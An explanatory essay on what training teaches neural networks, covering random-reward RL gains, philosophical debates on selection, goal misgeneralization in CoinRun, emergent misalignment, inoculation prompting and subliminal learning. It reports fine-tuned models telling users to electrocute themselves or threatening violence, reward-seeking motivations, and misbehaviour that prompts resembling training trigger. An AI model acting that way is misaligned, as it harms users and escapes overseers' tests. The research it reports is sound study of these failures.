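Shao and colleagues found that 65% of the model's answers contained Python code before training, although the model couldn't run it. It wrote the program and then its prediction of the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with about 28% of the others. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%, and the other uninformative rewards raised it to about 90% within 15 steps. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code.

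The team then changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward stopped helping when the team gave it only to answers without code. The wrong-answer reward still helped under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. The team points to less repetitive writing as another useful habit.

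This explains why more code would help but not why coin-flip rewards should produce more code. The team points to clipping, which GRPO uses to keep a token's probability from moving too far, since the program usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers. With a limit of 20%, a positive advantage has no further effect once the token's probability is above 1.2 times its old value, and a negative advantage has none once it is below 0.8 times.

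With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while the probability stays between these limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows with two examples why this favours likely tokens. For a token whose old probability was 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. For a token whose old probability was 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect, and the pushes that remain below it are all upward. What the model was already likely to write therefore becomes even more likely, whether it is right or wrong.

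When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, or arranged the batches so that it never applied, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Results varied widely between runs, and a few runs improved a great deal by chance, as one would expect when accidental credit builds up unchecked. The team first left the exact mechanism open, but in their revised abstract, from February 2026, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and add that such gains don't reflect a genuine improvement in ability.

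### What the replies found

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had seen MATH-500 in training, so they gave it only the first 60% of each problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them and gave the right answer to 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate was zero. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

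They then built a test of long arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which the model could not have memorised. True rewards, which here gave partial credit for close answers, improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that on MATH-500, random rewards had led the model to reproduce answers it had already memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to identify the layers that switch the model to memorised answers.

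The memory explanation is compatible with clipping, since the model already gives a memorised answer a high probability. But it doesn't easily explain Shao and colleagues' report that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, because recalling a stored answer wouldn't achieve that. Random arithmetic also differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. Wu and colleagues found that the model's tokens on random arithmetic typically had probabilities near 0.5, where clipping has little effect.

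Part of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the standard template that wraps each question in a chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised similar doubts about the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one. The original team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that a meaningless prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as the coin-flip rewards did.

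Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the contamination accounts. They calculate an upper limit on the bias from clipping and argue that it is too small to teach the model anything directly. They say clipping makes the model's choices less varied, which can help or hurt depending on the model. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model, so memorisation by Qwen2.5-Math can't fully explain the effect. The Llama gains conflict with the results of the two earlier teams. They also cite experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The disagreement over Llama is unresolved, and some of it may be due to chance, because training with random rewards is so erratic.

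None of the explanations requires the coin flips to contain information about mathematics. The random run suggests that most of the 29.1-point gain Qwen2.5-Math-7B made when trained on true answers would have happened anyway, and that the answer key added roughly 8 points on that test. If the team had trained the model only on true answers, they would naturally have attributed the whole gain to the key. For OLMo, which improved only with true answers, the content of the reward clearly mattered. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new methods on several families of models and including a run with spurious rewards as a control.

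The test scores alone wouldn't have shown that the two models had learned different things. After 150 steps, the model trained on true answers scored 78.2%, and the one trained on wrong answers scored nearly as high, at 73.6%. Both had started out using code on 325 of the 500 problems. The first now used code on 237, because it had become better at solving problems in ordinary language, while the second used code on 430.

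## Does anything in training amount to a reason?

Rewarding a model's answers by coin flip during training raised its mathematics score, even though a coin flip gives no reason to prefer one answer to another. An answer key does contain reasons of a sort, since it lists the right answers, but it affects the weights only through a score multiplied by a gradient. Writers on AI disagree about whether anything in this process counts as a reason. Philosophers and biologists have had much the same argument about natural selection, which also produces working designs without a designer.

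### Trial and error

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against building superhuman AI with present methods. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online material, they write that when engineers demand a new ability from an AI, nobody chooses the solution with a purpose in mind, and that the engineers get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer", which tweaks a hundred billion numbers "by trial and error".

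Trial and error usually means trying something, seeing how well it does, and keeping it if it does well. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, an introduction for general readers, uses the phrase this way. Its example is a program that plays every possible tic-tac-toe strategy against the others to find which wins most often.

In gradient descent, backpropagation calculates the slopes for both of the toy cow scorer's weights from one run at their current values. Each slope measures how the loss would respond if that weight alone were slightly different, a counterfactual the program works out without trying the change. A trial-and-error program would instead add random amounts to both weights, score the photograph again, and keep the change only if the loss fell. Ordinary training keeps the update without checking whether the loss fell, even if it goes up.

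"Trial and error" better describes other parts of the process. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and a checker scores them, although backpropagation still computes how to change the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe AI engineers adjusting the training code, seeing what happens, and learning from each other's experiments.

Their main point doesn't depend on the phrase. They want to explain why someone can understand the training code but not the model it produces, and a list of slopes doesn't show what a model has learned. The phrase is wrong about sensitivity, because the gradient contains exact information about small changes that a blind search lacks. It isn't wrong about property or purpose. "Stumbled" is also a fair word for how training arrives at its final network, since the slopes apply only near the current weights and no step compares the final network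 with the alternatives.

### Reasons that nobody had

A process without foresight can still produce things that exist for a reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. One of his examples is a ground-nesting bird that lures predators away from its chicks by flapping about as if it had a broken wing. Birds do this because it saved the chicks of earlier birds that did it. Neither the birds nor their ancestors had to understand this, and natural selection couldn't, because it has no mind.

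Dennett (2014), in *The Evolution of Reasons*, distinguishes asking how something came about from asking what it is for. He holds that only the first question has an answer when evolution starts, but that both eventually do. Rouse explains in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* that, on this view, organisms have reasons for what they do that they can't represent to themselves or give to others. Dennett also compared Gaudí's Sagrada Família with a termite mound of similar shape and said, "There is no Gaudí in the termite castle" (quoted in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*).

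The same description fits a trained network. Suppose a hidden unit that responds to green texture became influential because its activity helped to lower the loss on thousands of photographs. Then the unit is there because green texture helped to predict the label "cow", whether or not anyone looks inside the network. This explanation includes both the property the unit responds to and how the unit became influential, though no part of the training program represents either.

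However, a structure can be useful without existing for that reason. In the coin-flip experiment by Shao and colleagues, the model came to use Python code in nearly all its answers, and it was right more often when it used code. The rewards were random, so they couldn't have favoured code for its accuracy, though anyone who saw only the finished model would naturally conclude that they had. A free-floating rationale is a claim about history, so someone has to check it against what happened in training.

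Dennett thought we can fully understand natural selection only by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that the beliefs explain nothing, because "Mother Nature" simply does what she "desires". That criticism applies at least as well to an optimiser. Adam's running averages help to explain the size of its steps, but calling them beliefs about cows or grass would add nothing to that explanation.

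Ruth Millikan points out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that Dennett has to allow some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes, because he treats the intentional stance as basic. One person could then say that the texture unit is for detecting grass, and another that it is for detecting cows, without either being simply wrong. Other philosophers think causal facts can settle such questions.

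### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the main distinction in 1984 with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs. Each disc has smaller holes than the one above it. The cylinder also holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. If a child holds the toy upright and shakes it, the red balls stay at the top and the green ones reach the bottom.

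The balls the toy has selected are both green and small. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* small size only, because a ball gets through because of its size and its colour makes no difference. In biology, according to Sober (2010), *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but there was selection only for pumping, and the noise is a by-product.

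In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together in a population, natural selection can't favour one over the other. They start from the point that "selection for" is what philosophers call an intensional phrase. Fodor explains in *Against Darwinism* that in an intensional context we can't always swap two expressions that apply to exactly the same things. For example, if nature selected animals whose hearts pumped blood, it also selected animals whose hearts thumped, but it doesn't follow that it selected for thumping.

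As Sober sets out the argument, it has four steps:

- If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, certain what-ifs must be true. For example, silent hearts that pumped would have spread, and noisy hearts that didn't pump would not.
- Only two things could make these what-ifs true. Either a mind chose hearts for their pumping, or there are laws about which traits selection favours.
- Natural selection has no mind.
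- There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the creature and its surroundings.

It would follow that there was never selection for pumping rather than thumping.

In a reply to critics written for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they never doubted that the heart keeps animals alive by pumping, or that scientists can find this out. They claim that natural selection responds only to correlations between traits and reproductive success. It "can't look inside, and it can't run experiments". They contrast it with a farmer who breeds animals for better wool or more milk. The farmer also gets curly tails and floppy ears, but we can ask which trait the breeding was for.

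Sober answers that nothing has to pick out the right trait, just as the toy sorts by size without measuring anything. Selection for pumping is just the fact that pumping causes animals to leave more offspring. Experimenters can discover such facts, for example by muffling a heart that still pumps or by disabling one of two linked genes at a time, but the facts don't depend on anyone's mind. Stevan Harnad similarly argues in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* that by "select for" Darwin means only whatever enhances reproductive success.

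Sober also rejects the claim that there are no laws of evolution. He points out that there are laws of gravity even though the gravitational pull on the Earth depends on the mass of the sun, the moon and everything else. His biological example is R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios. If males outnumber females in a randomly mating population, and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there will be selection for producing daughters. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas a law of evolution would need separate terms for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. This is a reasonable objection to a single law covering all adaptations, but not to models like Fisher's, which cover one kind of case.

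They also object that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. John's being a bachelor can't explain why he is unmarried, because the two are the same thing. Likewise, if "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", then a trait's causing reproductive success can't explain why there was selection for it. This is true, but biologists mainly want to explain why almost every animal in a population now has a heart, and they can explain that by saying that hearts helped earlier animals reproduce.

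Fodor had already accepted part of what Sober's argument needs. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, quotes his admission that a sorting machine's structure determines what it sorts for, without a mind or a general law. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same. We can be more definite about neural network training, because its mechanism is a program we can read.

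### What backpropagation can tell apart

Backpropagation does something close to the "looking inside" that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say natural selection can't do. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. A harmful gene can therefore spread because it is next to a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking. Backpropagation computes a separate slope of the loss for each weight, even when the weights are often active together.

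Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units, one that responds to grass and one that responds to a cow's outline. Both have an activation of 1 on every cow photograph in the training set. The output is a weighted sum of their activations, with a weight of 1 for grass and 0 for the outline. If the target is 2, the output is 1 too low, and its error signal is −1. The grass unit's error signal is 1 · (−1) = −1, and the outline unit's is 0 · (−1) = 0.

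The weights into the grass unit therefore get credit and those into the outline unit get none, although the two units are always active together. The correlation between each unit's activity and success wouldn't distinguish them, but backpropagation does, because it follows the connections and calculates each unit's effect. In Sober's terms, this is selection for the grass unit's activity.

The weights leading out of the two units get equal credit, however, because the units are equally active. Both slopes are −1, so with a step size of 0.1 the weights become 1.1 and 0.1. The equal credit is correct even though the outline unit contributed nothing to the output, because raising either weight would lower the loss equally on these photographs.

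Training differs from the heart example, where pumping keeps an animal alive and thumping doesn't, even if the two always occur together. The loss depends only on the network's output and the label, so relying on grass would lower it just as well as relying on outlines. The person who labelled the photographs wrote "cow" because of the animal, much as the farmer chose sheep because of their wool, but the data don't record this. When two properties always occur together, nothing in the data determines which one the network should learn. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's conclusion is therefore more plausible for the properties a network learns than for the traits of animals, because the missing fact is about the labeller's intention.

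The network may still come to rely on one property more than the other, depending partly on the features it already has. The toy cow scorer, for example, multiplies the amount of outline and the amount of grass each by 0.2. A second scorer could treat grass the same way but double the outline measurement and multiply it by 0.1. The two scorers give every photograph the same score. Each then trains for one step on the half-hidden cow in the meadow, with the same label and a step size of 0.1.

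| Picture | Both scorers before | First scorer after | Second scorer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty meadow | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.34 |

The first scorer has learned more about grass and the second more about cows, although they behaved identically before the update and the photograph, label and update rule were the same. They learned different things only because one represents an outline more strongly than the other, and a weight's slope is proportional to the activation entering it.

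A property of the input affects the slopes in a layer only through the activations that reach that layer. If none of those activations differs between cows and horses, the update can't credit any weight in that layer for telling them apart. Training can build new features, because the error signals also change the layers below, but the slopes there depend on existing activations too, down to the pixels.

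### Whether the model receives a goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, at least for policy-gradient methods, a reward is a tool that "chisels" patterns of thought into a network. He thinks it is a mistake to describe reward as the goal that training gives a model, as people often do, and proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting something the network wants. He says much the same of losses.

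Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever makes the robot put rubbish away. That could be a habit of picking up objects that look like rubbish, which doesn't have to involve any representation of the button. Turner would call the robot a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose to have the button pressed, even when that meant leaving the rubbish where it was. He expects that robots trained this way mostly wouldn't choose that.

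The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, writing that it isn't always true of policy gradients. The two-unit network shows how such a claim can fail, since the outline unit's outgoing weight got full credit even though the unit had no part in producing the output. A gradient strengthens whatever would have made the rewarded action more likely, including connections the network wasn't using. Turner also suggests, more tentatively, that updates tend to follow concepts a learner already has. For example, someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

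Turner argues that selecting for high reward needn't produce a network that aims at reward. In his example, the agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, which is also the only red thing around. Training that selects for reward then selects equally for reaching the object and for reaching red things. In Sober's vocabulary this is selection *of* all three, and the reward alone doesn't determine which of them the agent will pursue when getting one no longer means getting the others.

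Researchers who worry more about reward-seeking start from the same observation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that an AI seeking reward, one with a collection of "chiselled" habits, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. *Physics of RL* adds that seeking reward is favoured whatever the task. A habit of picking up rubbish earns nothing when the task is to write a sonnet, so training on many different tasks could favour a general interest in reward. Turner allows for this possibility in his essay. He has since accepted that language models weaken one of his other arguments, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

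The essayist Gwern Branwen objects in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* that even a simple policy-gradient method can train a network that pursues reward. He describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps pulling left if the trainer stops training and moves the reward to the right lever. A recurrent network that receives a record of its past rewards pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after the switch, then changes to the other one, although its weights are no longer changing. The training rule contains no model of the levers, but it has produced a network that tracks where the reward is.

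This is a good objection to inferring from an optimiser's lack of goals that the network it trains has none. Branwen makes the same point with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who play Go to win. The lever example doesn't show that the network has reward as a goal in Turner's sense, though, because the network's task was to find the lever that gives reward, so doing the task and getting the reward were the same thing.

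The optimiser has no such purpose. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which scores how well it did. The loss is a success metric. People choose it, and the optimiser applies a fixed formula to its slopes. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini similarly point out that a cook uses a sieve to get the smallest particles, while a gold prospector uses one to keep the largest. Sober, discussing a toy that sorts balls by size, agrees that the toy doesn't determine whether its user wants the small balls or the big ones. Likewise, if someone reversed the sign of every update, the same backward pass would produce updates that made the scorer worse at recognising cows, and the optimiser would still apply them.

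## When two lessons fit the data equally well, which one is learned?

If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the labels can't determine whether a network learns to rely on cows or on grass. In a model with two weights, we can calculate what the model learns. It receives two inputs, s and 2s, where s varies between examples, and has to predict s. Its prediction is w₁ · s + w₂ · 2s, which is exactly right whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Weights of 1 and 0 use only the first input, weights of 0 and 0.5 use only the second, and infinitely many mixtures work equally well.

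Suppose both weights start at zero. The error's slope with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight's input, and the second input is always twice the first, so gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far. The error reaches zero when the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. The first input then contributes 0.2s to the prediction and the second contributes 0.8s. If the second input later flips sign, a model that used only the first input would still be right, but this model predicts 0.2s − 0.8s = −0.6s, which has the wrong sign.

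The loss is zero for all of these solutions, so it can't explain this outcome, which depends on the scale of the inputs and the starting weights. If the second input had been recorded in units four times as large, its value would have been s/2 instead of 2s. The weights would have ended at 0.8 and 0.4, the first input would have contributed 80% of the prediction, and the prediction after the flip would have been +0.6s. With the original inputs and starting weights of 0.5 and 0, training ends at 0.6 and 0.2, and the prediction after the flip is 0.2s.

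A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In this model, gradient descent reaches the solution closest to its starting point in straight-line distance. Starting from zero, it reaches the weights 0.2 and 0.4, which are about 0.45 away. The solution that uses only the second input is 0.5 away, and the one that uses only the first is 1 away. Optimisers based on other measures of distance have different biases.

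### How one feature starves another

The model would have given the first input a weight of 1 if it had been trained on that input alone. With the larger input present, that weight stopped at 0.2, because the larger input had already removed most of the error. This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The paper analysed classes in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some, where the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one.

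Starvation can be severe in classifiers. As with a language model's tokens, the slope of the loss with respect to the right answer's score usually has size 1 − p, where p is that answer's probability. If grass alone raises p from 0.5 to 0.99 on most cow photographs, the slope for those photographs shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. Their gradient on the weights for the cow's outline is then only a fiftieth as large as it was at the start.

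*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate, although a curved boundary arguably still matched the shape of the data better. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods of preventing overfitting did not change this result.

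Learning a straight boundary where a curved one would fit as well is an example of simplicity bias. This bias can be useful, as when SGD found the single mapping behind all of Dragutinović and colleagues' pairs of inputs and outputs. But "simple" here means easy for a particular network to learn from particular inputs, and in the two-input model, changing the units of measurement alone changed what was easy to learn.

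### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when two goals earn the same reward. In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) used a version in which the coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned anything. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward.

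The trained agent was good at the game, but when the team moved the coin to random places, it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained this way typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

More training of the same kind couldn't have settled which goal was right. An agent described in *CoinRun* (2023) trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. A modest change to the levels helped. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on levels where the coin was sometimes placed at random, and the more often it was, the less often the agents missed the coin. In the 2022 replication, scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

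This doesn't explain why the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. One likely reason is that policy-gradient training strengthens all the moves that led to the reward, and most of those were moves to the right, made long before the agent reached the coin. A habit of moving right would therefore have received credit throughout the level.

### From insecure code to general harm

In language models, the two lessons can differ much more. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. Those answers fit both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code, and a general one, to behave harmfully. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model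 told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

Most of the model's answers remained harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original team had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The context of the insecure code mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't arise when the original team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Writing flawed code for a user's security class does no harm, so such examples fit only the narrow lesson.

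Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then asked it to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion was to "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but to threaten the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

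Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately, in eight open models with up to 70 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.2. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on misaligned mathematics answers also gave a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. A test may therefore find no general misalignment because it uses the wrong questions.

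Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the strength of the effect, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. The two teams used different datasets and tests, and Domingues's team had no models in the size range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect most consistently. Domingues's team also trained each combination only once and used other language models to score the results. Its worst-affected model lost some general ability too, which may have inflated that model's score.

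The least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, had an average shift of 0.001. The team suggests that this may come from LoRA, the fine-tuning method they used. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. In this model, it could change the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. If so, what the model learned depended partly on which weights the training was allowed to change.

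### The narrow lesson and the general one

A model could fit the insecure-code data by changing only how it writes code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow solutions like this with general ones and found the general ones more efficient and more stable. A solution is efficient if a small change in the weights produces a good fit. Efficiency could affect which solution is learned, because in the two-input model gradient descent from zero reached the solution that needed the smallest change. If a model already has a feature for harmful behaviour in general, strengthening it may take less change than building a new feature for harmful behaviour only in code.

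Other evidence fits this account more loosely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to try to reach a different solution. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better in general. Such solutions may exist, since the team tried only a limited set of schedules.

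In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, however, the models usually learned the narrow lesson first. They saved the models at intervals during training and looked for the last point at which a model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than one trained on secure code. By then, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping there avoided the measured misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. In GPT-4o, where they couldn't save intermediate versions, reducing the step size to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

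They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. That is reasonable for code, but their test could have missed an early, weak change. In the parity experiments, the network's weights were changing in a useful direction long before this was visible in the loss. And when the team fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. The team could never prevent this while keeping 90% of the task performance. Reckless medical advice is much closer to general harm than insecure code is, so the narrow lesson may be harder to separate from the general one.

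The state of the model before fine-tuning also affects what it learns. Zhang and colleagues could predict a model's fine-grained alignment scores after fine-tuning from its activations on the test questions before fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for the training prompts and the test questions in partly overlapping directions. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which suggests that fine-tuning may erode existing good behaviour instead of teaching new bad behaviour.

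Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a misaligned "persona" the model already has, the model may respond to the intent the data imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself. They note that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to compare them properly. The explanations could be compatible. Data that imply bad intent could activate an existing persona, and training would then strengthen it because that lowers the loss efficiently.

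### Asking for the bad behaviour

If context affects which lesson a model learns, a trainer can change the lesson by changing the context. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing it afterwards. Two teams published papers using that name for the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code, with a system prompt before the conversation that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

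A small calculation shows how this could work. Let a be a general tendency to write insecure code, starting at 0, and b a tendency that acts only when the instruction is present. Fitting the training examples requires a total of 1. If the trainer leaves out the instruction, a has to rise all the way to 1. If the trainer includes it, the total is a + b, and a model that already follows the instruction well enough for b to start at 0.8 needs only another 0.2. The loss has the same slope with respect to a and b, so each rises by 0.1. Once the trainer removes the instruction, b no longer acts, and the remaining tendency is 0.1 instead of 1.

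The instruction has left little gradient for the general tendency, just as the larger input left little for the smaller one. The calculation also implies that if the instruction produced too much of the behaviour, say 1.2, training would lower both numbers by 0.1, and the general tendency, a, would end below zero.

In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar theory with harmless traits. In one experiment, they trained a model on playful, brief answers to half of a set of 3,372 instructions and tested it on the other half. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as one trained without that request but picked up almost none of the brevity. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted how training would affect that trait. In some cases, a prompt that brought out too much of the trait had the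 opposite effect, as in the calculation.

Inoculation doesn't stop the model from learning the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Prompts that only mentioned writing code, including one that told the model to write secure code, also brought it back to some extent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists further limits. In settings that didn't involve emergent misalignment, Wichers and colleagues' method made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues found that three practical countermeasures lowered the overall rate of misalignment, but certain prompts, some of them innocent, still triggered it. A model can therefore learn to link the behaviour to the training context, so that it behaves well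 in ordinary tests and badly when a prompt resembles its training.

### Learning to love owls from numbers

The answers in the coding experiment had at least some connection to harm. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model could also acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying, for example, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never received the owl prompt. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how the student then named owls when asked about animals and mentioned them in answers to everyday questions.

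The theory behind this assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher takes one small gradient step to lower a loss T, which measures how far the teacher is from having the trait. The teacher's weights change by Δ = −ε · ∇T, where ε is the step size. Its output on any input, such as a request for numbers, then changes by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

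The student now takes one step to match that output. With a squared-error loss, its weights change by

η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is its step size. To find out whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, we take the dot product of the two changes:

Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · ‖JΔ‖².

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or stays where it is if the teacher's change doesn't show in the chosen outputs. The teacher's change was downhill on T, so a small enough step by the student also lowers T or leaves it the same. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

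Suppose a model's liking for owls is w₁ + w₂ and its output on number tasks is w₁, with both weights starting at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its liking for owls becomes 0.2 and its number output becomes 0.1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match the number output raises only w₁ to 0.1. Its liking for owls also rises to 0.1, half the teacher's. If the student were instead a different model whose liking for owls is w₂ − w₁, matching the same number output would lower its liking to −0.1. The student acquires the teacher's trait only if the weights that affect the numbers affect the trait in the same way in both models.

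The theorem guarantees only the first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. After many steps, the slopes may change, and the student's updates may no longer follow the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora checked this in a small network in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). They gave the network ten outputs for the handwritten digits of MNIST and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

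Over 100 runs, the students recognised an average of 55% of the digits, compared with 10% by chance. Their gradients pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, which is within half a degree of a right angle. When the researchers removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the three extra outputs as well as before. A correlation this weak can therefore be enough to teach digit recognition when it persists through training.

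### How general is subliminal learning?

Language models are more complicated, partly because the student usually trains on numbers sampled from the teacher's output probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the teacher's prompt acts mainly as a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning gave the student a vector closely aligned with the teacher's, and undoing that change removed more than half of the acquired trait.

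This could explain why some preferences don't transfer. The team tried 16 animals, and students generally learned to like the ones whose vectors strongly changed the model's preferences. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and students didn't learn to like those animals. In separate experiments, students also learned random vectors, but their behaviour didn't recognisably change. On this account, the student imitates whatever shift the teacher has, but comes to prefer owls only if the model already represents owls strongly enough.

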